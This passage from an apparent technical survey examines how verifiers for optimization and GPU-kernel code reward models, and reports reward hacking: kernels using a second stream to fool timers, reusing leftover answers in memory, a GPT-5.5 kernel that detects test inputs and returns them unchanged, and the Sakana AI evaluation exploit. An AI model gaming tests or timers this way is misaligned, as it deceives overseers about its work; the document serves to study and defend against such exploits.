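*ORSMT* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such disagreements occur. It translated the written formulation and the program's model into exact logical form and passed both to an SMT solver, a tool that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold at once. The first query searches for a plan that the formulation allows and the code forbids, and the second searches for the reverse. For the SIRL tire response, the first query would find 12.5 planes and 12.5 trucks. If neither query finds a plan, a third checks whether the two models rank the plans in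 the same order.

Zhang and colleagues applied this check to 18,204 outputs from Qwen2.5 models of six sizes. Of the 4,931 outputs with a correct value, 4,588 also had a formulation that was proven to match the code. The other 343 had no such proof, though they may include cases the method could not decide. A system that reports both formulation and code could therefore give a misleading explanation with up to 7% of its correct values.

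Code can match its formulation even when both misrepresent the problem. Zhang and colleagues also repaired outputs, for example by rebuilding the code from the formulation. The share with a proven match rose from 43.2% to 88.2%, but only 40.2% of the repaired outputs had a correct value. More than half of the matched pairs therefore misrepresented the problem.

Tolerances can also hide errors. SIRL accepts any value within 0.01 of the label, so if the label is below 0.01, it accepts zero. A formulation whose best plan is to do nothing could earn the full reward. Labels this small can occur when the objective is a probability, or when a problem states a cost of $8,000 in millions. OMSO's training rule has the same weakness, but only for labels below 0.0001.

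OMSO's 5% test tolerance also hides a missing whole-number requirement, as it does in the tire problem, in an example Guan and colleagues use to illustrate their method, where a golf course must transport 80 guests with as few carts as possible. The optimal value is 29 carts with the requirement and 28.57 without it, an error of 1.5%. The test therefore counts as correct some of the untrained model's errors that training removes, and may understate the improvement. Chen and colleagues use a strict tolerance in their test but ignore errors in variable type. They argue that the affected variables typically stand for quantities such as time, which could reasonably be whole or fractional.

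Wrong labels do more damage than loose tolerances because they can reverse the reward. Suppose the tire problem had the label 25, which the ten-role vote would produce if six roles omitted the whole-number requirement. In the group of eight from the first example, the two responses that return 26 would get an advantage of −1.73 instead of +1.73, and the six faulty ones would get +0.58. The update would train the policy to omit that requirement.

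A wrong label does less harm when no response reproduces it, because a group in which every program runs and none matches has no effect on training. Labels that repeat the policy's own mistakes are the dangerous ones, and they are most likely when a similar model produced the labels. SIRL and OMSO both corrected wrong answers in widely used test sets.

SIRL's second-stage bonus can give a wrong formulation a higher reward than a correct one. A tire formulation that omits the budget but includes an unnecessary binary variable would earn one point more than a plain, correct formulation. The model trained with the bonus from the start scored lower on NL4OPT, possibly because it used advanced techniques where they do not belong, but Chen and colleagues did not examine this explanation.

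### How often a match hides an error

To find out how many matching responses are wrong, someone has to read them. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *OptArgus*, had experts in operations research do this for 6,292 responses, produced by 13 models on the same 484 problems. They first drew up a classification of 83 error types in four families. The tire examples in this table show how differently the families can affect the optimal value:

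| Family | Types | Example in the tire problem | Optimal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 18 | minimizing cost instead of trips | 21,500 |
| Variable | 18 | allowing fractions of trips | 25 |
| Constraint | 31 | leaving the budget out of the formulation | 26 |
| Implementation | 16 | stating the budget in the formulation but not in the code | 26 |

The experts compared each problem's text, the written formulation and the code with reference versions that they had already checked. A response counted as fully correct only if all three agreed in meaning. It could use different variables or a different layout. Results for seven of the models show how far this judgement can depart from value matching:

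| Model | Matching values, of 484 | Fully correct | Errors among the matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIRL, 7 billion parameters | 437 | 348 | 20.4% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 429 | 412 | 4.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 414 | 393 | 5.1% |
| OptMATH, 7 billion parameters | 402 | 344 | 14.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 388 | 384 | 1.0% |
| ORLM, 8 billion parameters | 354 | 244 | 31.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 343 | 259 | 24.5% |

The last column gives the share of accepted responses that are hacked when a verifier accepts every matching value. Across all 13 models, that share is 12.1%, or 580 of 4,788 matches. SIRL ranks first of the 13 by matching values and seventh by fully correct responses. OptMATH is the same size as SIRL and also comes from the Qwen2.5 family, but it learned by imitating worked solutions. SIRL matched 35 more values than OptMATH but gave only four more fully correct responses.

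The data do not establish that SIRL's solver reward caused this. ORLM also learned from worked solutions and did worse, and Qwen3-32B is a general model with no special training in optimization. Li and colleagues did not test SIRL's base model, so we cannot tell from these figures whether training raised or lowered SIRL's share of errors.

The share of wrong programs could also be considerably lower than 20.4%, because the experts judged the written formulation as well as the code. They would presumably count SIRL's tire response as an error even though its program is right. Li and colleagues do not report how many of the 89 faulty matches contained faulty code.

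In *SemOPT*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a second estimate from 100 linear problems with reference formulations. They turned each formulation into a graph, with variables and constraints as nodes and coefficients on the connections, and counted the edits needed to turn the response's graph into the reference graph. They examined the formulations by hand where this comparison disagreed with value matching.

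| Method | Identical graph | Correct after manual check | Matching value |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIRL | 36 | 36 | 38 |
| SemOPT | 44 | 47 | 49 |

If the labels are right, every correct formulation produces a matching value, so the number of matches is an upper bound on the number of correct formulations. The graph comparison gives a lower bound, because a correct formulation can differ from the reference. In one problem, the reference required the number of trucks to be non-negative, and the response also required it to be a whole number, which was equally valid.

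In one of the false matches, an investment had to total 200,000 yuan. The response allowed any total up to that amount, but its optimal value was still correct because the best plan spent all of it. A table of omissions would lead us to expect this kind of error, in which a weakened constraint does not change the optimum for the given numbers.

By this estimate, two of SIRL's 38 matches were wrong, or about 5%, far below the 20.4% that Li and colleagues found. Two cases are too few to establish a rate, and the studies also measured different things. Graph comparison checks the mathematical model and would probably miss an error in the explanation. Linear problems also leave less room for errors about whole numbers. The rate is likely to vary with the model, the problems and the definition of an error, so a designer would need to measure it on responses from their own system.

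Newer models make fewer hidden errors on easy problems. Li and colleagues left GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.1-Pro out of their study because these models would have made too few errors on the 484 problems. On harder work, formulation remains difficult for strong models. *OR-License* (2026) evaluated 11 models on complete operations research projects, and errors in implementation and delivery were the largest category for only two of them. For Claude Opus 5, static constraint errors made up 42.7% of all recorded errors. These figures do not measure how many errors a value check would have missed.

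### Which errors solver feedback corrects

Guan and colleagues examined how training with solver rewards changed the kinds of errors a model made. Two graduate students in mathematics assessed the responses the model gave to 516 OptiBench problems before and after OMSO training, and a senior researcher settled disagreements.

| Assessment | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Fully correct | 51.55% | 63.37% |
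| Variable error | 6.59% | 0.78% |
| Constraint error | 18.02% | 16.09% |
| Objective error | 12.98% | 12.60% |
| Implementation error | 10.85% | 7.17% |

Each response is counted in only one row. Variable errors fell from 34 responses to 4, and constraint errors fell from 93 to 83. The drop in variable errors accounts for about half of the 61 additional correct responses, although variable errors were initially the smallest group.

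Part of the explanation may be that the reward detects variable errors more reliably than constraint errors. Omitting a whole-number requirement often changes the optimal value, as in the tire and golf problems, so the response loses its points. A missing constraint often leaves the value unchanged, in which case training reinforces the faulty response. Constraints may also be harder to learn, because many follow from the situation without appearing in the text, and a reward of zero does not identify which one is missing. Guan and colleagues mainly give the first explanation. They find solver feedback most effective for errors that directly affect feasibility and the objective value, and add that some remaining errors require a deeper understanding of the problem. The table does not show which faulty responses had matching values, so it cannot separate the two explanations.

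A second assessment in the same paper points to a larger problem with constraints. Annotators judged the constraint code correct in 58.3% of responses before training and 59.7% after, compared with 78.7% for ORLM, which learned from complete programs. Yet ORLM matched slightly fewer optimal values than OMSO on all of OptiBench, 60.96% against 62.95%. Value matching may therefore miss a real advantage of training on worked solutions, although the results of Li and colleagues for a different version of ORLM suggest otherwise.

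After training, 63.37% of responses counted as fully correct in one assessment, but only 59.7% had correct constraint code in the other. Either the annotators used a stricter standard for the second figure, or at least 3.7% of the responses were counted as fully correct despite faulty constraints. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The large fall in variable errors is still convincing, but the exact level of constraint errors is uncertain.

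Feedback has similar limits when a model uses it to revise an answer rather than to train. Zhou and colleagues distinguish syntactic errors, where the program crashes or the solver finds the formulation infeasible, from semantic errors, where the program returns a value for the wrong problem. On IndustryOR, semantic errors were more common. Three rounds of self-reflection, in which the model reviews its earlier attempt and tries again, repaired 66.7% of the syntactic errors but only 21.4% of the semantic ones. Semantic errors are harder to repair because the program runs normally, so the model has no error message to start from and no reason to doubt its formulation.

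The survey *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026) attributes 21–31% of failures to pure coding errors, so returning error messages to the model does not address most failures. It also cites an extreme case in which 91.1% of DeepSeek-V3.2's programs gave feasible solver results on problems that combine several parts, but only 0.5% of the formulations were correct. On such problems, the point SIRL gives for code that runs would mostly go to wrong formulations.

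### A learned check on meaning

Since the solver cannot compare a formulation with the problem text, Zhou and colleagues trained a language model to do so. This semantic reward model takes the problem and the program and returns a score between 0 and 1 for how well they agree. When SemOPT answers a question, it accepts the first program if that program runs and scores above 0.6. Otherwise, it searches over modeling strategies, formulations and programs, using the scores to choose promising branches.

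The reward model started as Qwen3-4B, with its text output replaced by a single number. Its training data came from 3,000 problems with known optimal values. A language model wrote several programs for each problem, and Zhou and colleagues discarded those that crashed or were infeasible. The remaining programs became positive examples if their value matched the known optimal value and negative examples otherwise.

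They then made further negative examples by damaging the positive ones. Ten kinds of change were available, including dropping a constraint, reversing an inequality, removing a variable's bounds and allowing fractions where the program required whole numbers. Training used pairs of one positive and one negative example for the same problem and minimized

```
loss = −log σ(score of the positive − score of the negative)
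```

where σ is the function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The scores here are the raw ones, before conversion to the range from 0 to 1. The loss is small when the positive example scores much higher than the negative one.

The resulting model responds to the text. In one test, a problem required whole quantities of food, and a program that enforced this scored 0.72. When Zhou and colleagues changed the text to allow fractions but left the program alone, the score fell to 0.41. This is only one example, but value matching could not have detected the change, because a solver would have returned the same value both times.

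The scores are not reliable, however. On three test sets, the probability that a correct program scored higher than an incorrect one was between 0.74 and 0.83, where guessing would give 0.5. On NL4OPT, the model would score the incorrect program higher in about one pair in four. For the untrained Qwen3-4B, the probability was between 0.55 and 0.62, so the training clearly helped.

The main weakness is in the positive examples. Zhou and colleagues define them as programs that are faithful to the problem and return the right value, but their selection rule tests only the value. A tire program that leaves out the budget still returns the right value, 26, so it would become a positive example. The reward model would then learn to approve an error it is supposed to detect.

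The damaged programs correct this only in part. Dropping the budget from a correct tire program produces a negative example that also returns 26, which is the kind of example needed to train the reward model. But the same program could be labeled positive if the language model wrote it and negative if Zhou and colleagues produced it by damaging a correct version. Some changes are also harmless, such as removing the lower bounds on planes and trucks, which leaves the set of possible plans unchanged, yet the result would count as a negative example. The paper does not report checking a sample of both groups by hand, which would show how common these conflicts are.

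A reward model can learn something useful from imperfect examples if most of their labels are right. On the 100 linear problems, the manual check found 47 correct formulations from SemOPT and 36 from SIRL, so SemOPT's advantage is not just a product of value matching. SemOPT also used a different language model and searched over many candidates, so this comparison does not show how much of the advantage came from the reward model. In a separate test on three harder benchmarks, Zhou and colleagues kept the search but replaced the reward model with a general language model. Accuracy, measured only by value matching, fell by 4.5 to 5.6 points.

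## Compilers, test runs and timers as rewards, and what they miss

Most programs have no optimal value to compare with a label, so the verifier usually compiles a model's code, runs it on test inputs and, if speed matters, times it. Each step rejects some wrong programs that passed the previous one but lets others through.

ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, is a simple example of a neural network operation. It replaces every negative number in an array with zero and leaves the other numbers alone, so −2, 3, −1, 5 becomes 0, 3, 0, 5.

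| Step | What passing establishes | A wrong ReLU that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Parse | The text follows the language's grammar | One that returns an undefined variable |
| Compile | Names exist and types fit together | An empty function |
| Run | The program ends in time and reports no error | One that returns only zeros |
| Pass the tests | Outputs match on the tested inputs | One that returns stored answers |
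| Run fast | Little time passes between two clock readings | One that returns before finishing its work |

### From parsing to passing tests

Rewards of this kind are older than the name RLVR. In 2022, CompCoder rewarded a model when its code compiled. CodeRL, from the same year, added unit tests, which compare a function's output with a known answer. It gave −1 to code that did not compile, −0.6 to code that crashed, −0.3 to code that failed a test and +1 to code that passed them all. In 2023, RLTF used the location of an error to penalize the lines responsible. On CodeRL's scale, a ReLU function that did nothing would get −0.3 for running and failing a test, which is more than a serious attempt that crashed would get. SIRL's point for running code could also favor code that does nothing over a serious attempt that crashes.

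Parsing is the easiest check to apply, because it needs neither a test nor a reference solution. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) compares a parsing reward with one based on Pylint, a program that looks for likely mistakes and poor style in Python code. Pylint's score can take many values, so it separates responses that would get the same parsing reward. But Pylint doesn't check whether a function does what it is meant to do, so a well-documented ReLU that returns its input unchanged would score as well as a correct one.

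Compiling shows more, because a compiler also checks that types match. *AMDKernelVault* (2026), a project that trains models to write code for AMD's graphics processors, gives 0.4 points for code that compiles. Like SIRL's partial credit, this helps while few attempts are correct, but an empty function earns the same points.

Running the code reveals crashes and, if the verifier sets a time limit, endless loops. *CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counts a program as executable if it finishes within 1,000 times the reference's running time. On a graphics processor, a program may fail without producing an error. Wafer, a startup working on AI-written code for these processors, found a program that used more on-chip memory than the hardware allowed. The program kept running and read whatever data was at the overflowed address. Wafer now checks that repeated runs give exactly the same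 output. This check may reject some correct programs, because parallel additions can finish in a different order each time and round differently.

Passing tests is the first evidence about what the function computes, and it covers only the tested inputs. If the tests are fixed and the policy can see them, this function passes:

```
def relu(xs):
    if xs == [-2, 3, -1, 5]:
        return [0, 3, 0, 5]
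```

Random inputs prevent a policy from storing the answers in advance, but they may still be too much alike. If every number lies between 0 and 1, a function that returns its input unchanged gives the same outputs as ReLU. Adding more inputs of the same kind does not help. Li and colleagues raised the number of random inputs from the usual five to 1,000, and this function would pass all 1,000.

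Designers can measure how much of a program its tests run. *Improving Assembly Code Performance with Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to rewrite assembly code, the low-level instructions that a compiler produces. The reward combined passing tests with speed. The model's programs passed their tests 96.0% of the time and ran 1.47 times as fast, on average, as the output of the standard compiler gcc at its -O3 optimization setting. A later version of the paper, *SuperCoder* (2025), reports that the tests ran 96.2% of lines and 87.3% of branches, the alternative paths through a program. That coverage is high for a test suite, but the tests missed about one branch in eight, and an optimized program could get any of those wrong and still pass. For example, ReLU has one branch for negative numbers and one for the rest, and tests without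 negative numbers miss the first.

### Adding speed to the reward

Writing GPU kernels is the clearest case of a task that rewards both correctness and speed. A kernel is a small program that runs in many parallel threads on a GPU, or graphics processor. Programmers write kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its GPUs, or in Triton, a simpler language based on Python. *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) contains 250 tasks, each with a reference program in PyTorch, a widely used neural network library. The model has to write a faster replacement. The benchmark's main measure, fast_p, is the percentage of kernels that are correct and more than p times as fast as the reference.

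Three recent systems turn this into a reward in different ways. Besides *AMDKernelVault*, they are the work of Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. Kernel*, who trained a 14-billion-parameter model to write Triton, and of Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, who work at the company Makora. In these formulas, s is the speedup, the reference's running time divided by the kernel's, and σ again turns any number into one between 0 and 1:

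```
AMDKernelVault            0.4 if it compiles, + 1 if correct,
                          + min(0.375 × (log₂ s)², 1.5) if also faster
Liu and colleagues        1 + min(s, 3) if correct, otherwise 0
Tehrani and colleagues    σ(1 + s − 1.8) if correct, otherwise 0
```

The ReLU kernel would earn these rewards:

| Generated ReLU | AMDKernelVault | Liu and colleagues | Tehrani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
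| Does not compile | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Empty, compiles | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct, as fast as the reference | 1.4 | 2 | 0.55 |
| Correct, twice as fast | 1.78 | 3 | 0.77 |
| Returns its input, "374 times as fast" | 2.9 | 4 | 1.00 |

The last row comes from *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which tested seven leading models on the KernelBench tasks. For ReLU, GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that checked whether the input array had the size used in the test and, if so, returned it unchanged. The standard test used only numbers between 0 and 1, which ReLU leaves unchanged, so the output was correct and the measured speedup was 374. All three formulas would give this kernel the highest possible reward.

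All three formulas limit the points for speed, partly because timing errors can produce absurdly high values. The limit also keeps one extreme value from hiding the differences between the other responses in a group. Suppose all eight ReLU kernels in a group pass the tests. One runs at half the reference's speed, five match it, one is twice as fast, and the last returns its input unchanged at 374 times the speed. With the raw speedup as the reward, GRPO would give the last kernel an advantage of +2.65 and the real improvement −0.37, almost the same as the slow kernel's −0.38. With speedups limited to 3, the real improvement would get +0.92 and the slow kernel −1.09, but the kernel that returns its input would still get the largest advantage, +2.26. A limit therefore preserves the distinction between good and bad genuine kernels but doesn't stop the policy from learning the exploit.

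### Work outside the timed interval

CUDA-L1 is the best-documented case of a model learning to exploit a timer during training. Li and colleagues trained a model on KernelBench with speedup as the reward, and it exploited a flaw in how the benchmark measured time.

A GPU takes its work from queues called streams. The main program puts a task in a stream and continues without waiting for the task to finish. KernelBench's timer placed one marker in the main stream before the generated code and another after it, and measured the time between the two. If the code put its work in a second stream, the main stream was left almost empty, and the GPU reached the second marker almost immediately after the first. The evaluation then waited for the whole GPU to finish, so the output was complete and correct when it was checked. A ReLU kernel written this way would appear extremely fast even though it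 took as long as any other.

In the first version of the training, 82 of the 250 generated programs (32.8%) used this exploit, and the overall speedup appeared to be 18x. Li and colleagues concluded that instructions in the prompt could not solve the problem and changed the timer to wait for every stream to finish before recording the end time. Their final model has an average speedup of 3.12x and a median of 1.42x.

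Users on GitHub found a second exploit in the published code. Some programs returned an object that looked like a result but held only the inputs and a method for computing the answer. They did the calculation only when the verifier compared the outputs, after the timer had stopped. Before the timer stops, Li and colleagues now check that the output is an ordinary PyTorch array with its own memory on the right device.

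The model also learned to make the task smaller by reducing quantities such as the batch size, and to store earlier results. One program that stored results recorded each input's memory address and returned the old output when a new input appeared at the same address. That output came from different data and should have failed the test, but in a few cases the difference was within the tolerance. The paper does not report how often these exploits occurred.

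Li and colleagues had timed the kernels carefully. They gave each kernel its own GPU, ran it alternately with the reference for 30 minutes, and took the median of seven averages. If a kernel was more than three times as fast as the reference, or more than twice as fast as the previous best, they repeated the measurement on another GPU and required the two results to agree within 10%. These steps remove random error, but they don't detect work in a second stream, because the measured time would be wrong by the same amount on every GPU.

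Li and colleagues repaired the timer and added a language model that inspects the code whenever the reward jumps. The model compares the code with the three most similar cases in a growing database of known exploits. They also limited each reward to within 1.5 standard deviations of the mean.

### Answers left in memory

A verifier has to compute the right answer to check the output, and generated code can sometimes access that answer. *KernelBench v0.1*, an update from the group behind the benchmark, Scaling Intelligence Lab, lists this among the common exploits. For example, the reference ReLU runs first and writes 0, 3, 0, 5 to memory. When the program no longer needs that block of memory, the system frees it without erasing it. A generated kernel that requests an array of the same size may receive the same block. If the kernel then returns the array without computing anything, the output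 is correct.

The best-known failure of a kernel verifier also involved memory. In February 2025 the Japanese startup Sakana AI published a system that uses existing language models to write CUDA kernels, keeps the fastest ones and combines them into new candidates. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad et al., 2025) reported speedups of up to 381x for single operations and a median speedup of 1.34x over all 250 KernelBench tasks. Sakana already knew that its system could cheat, and had discarded some early results in which kernels reused the output of a previous PyTorch run.

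Outside readers soon found that they could not reproduce the speedups. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), a Twitter user examined some of the published kernels and noticed that they exploited the evaluation code. Sakana AI confirmed this in a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (Halfacree, 2025). The system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases, and other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. The company apologized, strengthened its evaluation and promised a revised paper.

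Sakana AI's system generated many kernels and kept those with the highest scores, without updating any model's parameters. This selection was enough to favor kernels that used exploits. A weak verifier is therefore also a problem for search without training, although a search has to find an exploit again on new tasks, while a trained policy carries it over.

### Kernels that contribute nothing

A model can also return correct results without writing a useful kernel. The simplest way is to call PyTorch's own ReLU, which gives the right output at a speedup of about 1 and earns half of the maximum reward under Liu and colleagues' formula. The usual remedy is to require a kernel in the response, but the model can meet that requirement with a kernel that isn't useful.

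AutoTriton, an earlier model trained by reinforcement learning, received zero reward for any response without the marker that declares a Triton kernel. When Liu and colleagues tested the released model on KernelBench's simplest tasks, about 10% of its code was still exploitative. Some of it declared a kernel but never called it. In another example, the code skipped the real calculation when PyTorch was in training mode, the default, and so appeared faster than it was.

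Tehrani and colleagues identified six exploits of this kind while training GPT-5. They first search the code for a kernel that the main function refers to, directly or through other functions, and give no reward if there is none. Liu and colleagues instead record which Triton kernels actually run, in both training and evaluation mode, and mark the response as incorrect if none does. Applied to ReLU, the published rules would have these results:

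| Exploit | ReLU version | Search of the code | Record of kernels run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Calls PyTorch's ReLU and has no kernel | rejects | rejects |
| Forgotten kernel | Defines a kernel but never calls it | rejects | rejects |
| Ghost optimization | Calls the kernel only under a condition that never holds | accepts | rejects |
| Identity kernel | Calls PyTorch's ReLU, then copies the result with a kernel | accepts | accepts |
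| No-op kernel | Calls PyTorch's ReLU and adds zero with a kernel | accepts | accepts |
| Unused output | Runs a kernel and ignores its result | accepts | accepts |

Recording what runs is the stronger check, but neither method shows that the kernel does useful work. To check that, Tehrani and colleagues use GPT-5 as a judge and give it a list of known exploits and a category for new ones. They do not report how often each exploit occurred or how many the judge missed.

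Some correct kernels leave the slowest part of a task unchanged. In a task that multiplies two large matrices and then applies ReLU, nearly all of the time goes into the multiplication. A policy can write a correct kernel for ReLU alone and leave the multiplication to PyTorch. Liu and colleagues call this lazy optimization. In their early training runs, the share of kernels at least as fast as the reference kept rising, while the share at least 1.2 times as fast stopped improving after about 100 steps. For AutoTriton, the two shares were 30.6% and 9.2% on tasks that combine several operations. These kernels are correct and earn a modest reward, so they are not accepted errors in the usual sense, but they show that a reward for correctness can draw a policy toward the easiest part of a task. Liu and colleagues added a reward based on detailed timing, which favors kernels that speed up the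 slow parts.

The reward used by Tehrani and colleagues had a similar effect. Training raised the share of correct kernels on their 264 test problems from 43.7% to 77.0%, but the share that beat PyTorch's compiler rose only from 14.8% to 21.8%. They attribute the smaller gain partly to their reward formula, which already gives 0.55 out of 1 to a correct kernel that only matches the compiler.

*MusaCoder* (2026), a system for GPUs made by the Chinese company Moore Threads, applies the checks in sequence. A kernel can earn points for speed only if it compiles, passes the tests and doesn't fall back on forbidden PyTorch functions. An abnormally high speedup counts as a failure. This rule would exclude the ReLU kernel that returns its input, but it could also exclude a rare, large, real improvement.

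### Slow references and flawed tasks

A very high speedup can also mean that the reference is slow. One KernelBench task multiplies a diagonal matrix, which has zeros everywhere except on its diagonal, by an ordinary matrix. The reference builds the whole diagonal matrix and does a full matrix multiplication. Multiplying each row of the second matrix by the matching diagonal entry gives the same result with a tiny fraction of the work.

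CUDA-L1 found this shortcut, and Li and colleagues present the resulting 64-fold speedup as a highlight. In Sakana AI's revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) use a kernel with the same shortcut and a 51-fold speedup as an example of how models exploit a badly designed task. They don't dispute that the kernel is correct, but the two groups differ over the intended task. The kernel succeeds if the aim is any faster program with the same output, but it is weak evidence of skill in programming GPUs, since a better line of PyTorch would have achieved much the same speedup.

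In another task, the last steps include a softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into proportions that add up to 1. Here the list contains only one number, so the proportion is always 1 and the correct output doesn't depend on the input. A kernel that inserts the constant was 124 times as fast as the reference. Other tasks have outputs so close to zero that a kernel returning only zeros passes. SIRL's tolerance has the same weakness for very small labels. KernelBench allowed a difference of 0.01 by default, according to *The FM Agent* (2025), which used 0.0001 in its own tests.

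When Lange, Sun and colleagues removed the tasks they considered compromised, the average speedup of their system fell from 3.13 to 1.49. The drop is only partly a measure of cheating, because they excluded more than 80 of 200 tasks, most of them only because a language model had judged the reference to be inefficient. For the rest of their work they built a new benchmark, robust-kbench, which varies the input sizes, starting values and random seeds and allows a difference of only 0.00001.

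Zhang and colleagues separated the two effects for the models they tested in May 2026. They turned on TF32 in the reference. In this mode, recent Nvidia GPUs multiply matrices much faster at slightly lower precision, and any PyTorch user can enable it with one line of code. A generated kernel that uses TF32 looks fast next to a reference that does not. They also ran each kernel on three further sets of inputs, made by multiplying the original numbers by 3, 0.01 and −1. The ReLU kernel that returns its input passes the first two sets and fails the third. Varying the size of the array would not have exposed it, because it switches to a correct calculation for any other size.

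With both changes, GPT-5.5's average speedup fell from 1.43 to 0.88, so its kernels were slower than PyTorch on average. No other model had a higher average. Most of the drop came from the faster reference. On tasks that combine several operations, it alone reduced GPT-5.5's speedup from 1.67 to 0.88, and the new inputs reduced it further to 0.85. The new inputs mattered more on single operations such as ReLU, where they lowered the speedup from 1.37 to 1.17. The new inputs alone affected 11.6% of the problems, but that is not the rate of cheating, because some of those kernels failed due to ordinary numerical errors.

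However, the models can also write fast kernels. In a lower-precision format for which PyTorch already uses the fast hardware by default, GPT-5.5 reached an average speedup of 1.63 on the combined operations. The choice of reference determines which of these abilities is rewarded. If the reference is slow, the policy earns reward for turning on a setting, and correctness tests won't catch this because the resulting kernel is correct.

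### Noise and physical limits

Even a timer that hasn't been tampered with gives a slightly different reading each time. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (Chambon, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that simply adding running time to the reward often makes training fail. The programs become hardly any faster, and more of them can be wrong. In a group of correct programs with nearly equal speeds, the differences in reward are mostly noise, and GRPO enlarges them by dividing by the standard deviation.

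Chambon and colleagues addressed this with larger test inputs, a calibrated sandbox and a modified version of GRPO. They also simulated different reward formulas before training to choose the most promising. On their stricter measure, which accounts for both speed and correctness, the success rate of first attempts rose from 18.0% to 31.3% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 30.7% to 50.4% for a 32-billion-parameter one.

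Larger inputs help because starting a kernel takes a fixed amount of time. In the first version of KernelBench, the ReLU task took 0.013 milliseconds on an H100 processor, so the measurement may have consisted largely of this overhead. The Scaling Intelligence Lab enlarged the task until it took 6.97 milliseconds. Tehrani and colleagues trained only on problems whose reference takes between 1 millisecond and 1 second. *AMDKernelVault*'s formula reduces the effect of noise by squaring the logarithm of the speedup, so an apparent gain of 10% earns only 0.007 points, while a kernel that is twice as fast earns 0.375.

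The Scaling Intelligence Lab also recommends comparing the measured time with the minimum the hardware allows. Suppose ReLU has to process a billion four-byte numbers. The kernel must read 4 gigabytes and write another 4, and an H100 can move at most 3.35 terabytes per second. No real ReLU can therefore finish in less than about 2.4 milliseconds, and a kernel timed at 0.02 milliseconds cannot have done the work in that time. Without knowing the exploit, a tester could use this comparison to catch kernels that return their input, reuse leftover answers or do work in a second stream, as long as the measured time is below the hardware minimum. The comparison cannot expose a kernel that falsely appears 1.5 times as fast if a real kernel could also reach that speed.

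### Proving that optimized code matches the original

Translation validation tries to prove that two programs agree on every input, whereas tests compare them on a limited number of inputs. Compiler developers use it to check optimizations, which replace code with a faster version that should behave the same way. The original program serves as the specification, so nobody has to write a separate one, but any error in the original also becomes part of the specification.

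The leading tool for LLVM, the system on which many compilers are built, is Alive2. It turns both versions into logical formulas and passes them to an SMT solver, the kind of tool that ORSMT used to compare formulations with code. The query asks for an input on which the new version does something that the original does not allow. Here is ReLU for a single whole number of 32 bits:

```
original     if x < 0 then 0 else x
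version A    x & ~(x >> 31)
version B    x
```

In version A, the shift fills all 32 bits with the sign bit of x, and the remaining operations use the result to set x to zero if it is negative. The solver can prove that none of the 4.3 billion possible inputs gives a different result. For version B, it would return a counterexample such as −1. A test suite without negative numbers would accept both versions.

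The requirement is a little weaker than equality, because the optimized program only has to match the original where the original's behavior is defined. LLVM leaves a program's behavior undefined in some situations, and in those the optimized version may do anything.

Coverage is the main limitation. Alive2 is a bounded tool, so it checks loops only up to a fixed number of repetitions. The ReLU in the previous example handles one number, but a useful one loops over an array. If the bound is eight repetitions, the proof doesn't cover longer arrays, and an optimized version that processes numbers in blocks of 16 could contain an error that the check never reaches. The solver may also run out of time on complicated code. GPU kernels are harder still to verify, because they run many parallel threads and often add numbers in a different order from the reference, which changes the last digits.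 A strict equality check would reject such a kernel even if it were accurate enough for its purpose.

*LLM-VeriOpt* (2026) uses GRPO to train Qwen-3B to optimize LLVM code, with Alive2's verdict as part of the reward. When Alive2 can reach a verdict, this replaces the evidence from a few test inputs with a proof. The model also learns to produce feedback on the correctness of its own code and to revise the code accordingly.

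The designer of such a reward has to decide how to score an output when Alive2 reaches no verdict. If a time-out counts as a failure, a correct but complicated optimization earns no more than a wrong one, and the policy learns to make small, simple changes. If a time-out earns points, the policy can collect them by writing code too complicated to check. The reward also needs a term for improvement, because a policy could otherwise earn full marks by copying the original program, which is always equivalent to itself.

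*Verified Learning for Compiler Optimization* (2026) uses Alive2 to check a fine-tuned model's proposed optimizations, but not as a reward. If a check fails, the model tries again with Alive2's feedback. The optimizations were conservative and did not outperform Wyvern, an existing optimizer. The advantage of this approach is that Alive2's guarantee applies to any code that passes, however the model was trained. Using Alive2 as a reward only makes correct code more likely, so a system trained that way still needs to run the check on its final output.

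*Compiler-Runtime Co-operative Chain of Verification for LLM-Based Code Optimization* (2026) adds runtime checks for code that Alive2 cannot decide. Its method, CoV, first runs lightweight tests, then attempts a proof, and inserts runtime checks only where the proof fails. This makes more optimizations usable, but the checks reduce the speedup.

Designers can avoid the problem by limiting what the model may change. In *Compiler-R1* (2025), the model tunes the compiler's existing optimizations instead of writing the optimized code itself, and the reward depends on the result. Its choices produced programs with 8.46% fewer instructions on average than LLVM's own setting for small code did. The programs' correctness depends on the compiler, and instruction counts have no noise. However, a program with fewer instructions is not always faster, and the model cannot discover optimizations that the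 compiler lacks.

*LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (2026) presents Trivet, in which a language model writes a proof that an optimization is valid and the proof checker Lean verifies it. Such a proof can in principle cover loops of any length, because it can use induction instead of examining each repetition. Trivet's evaluation covers 148 LLVM transformations, far fewer than the millions of responses that a training run has to score.

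## Proof checkers and program verifiers as rewards, and what they miss

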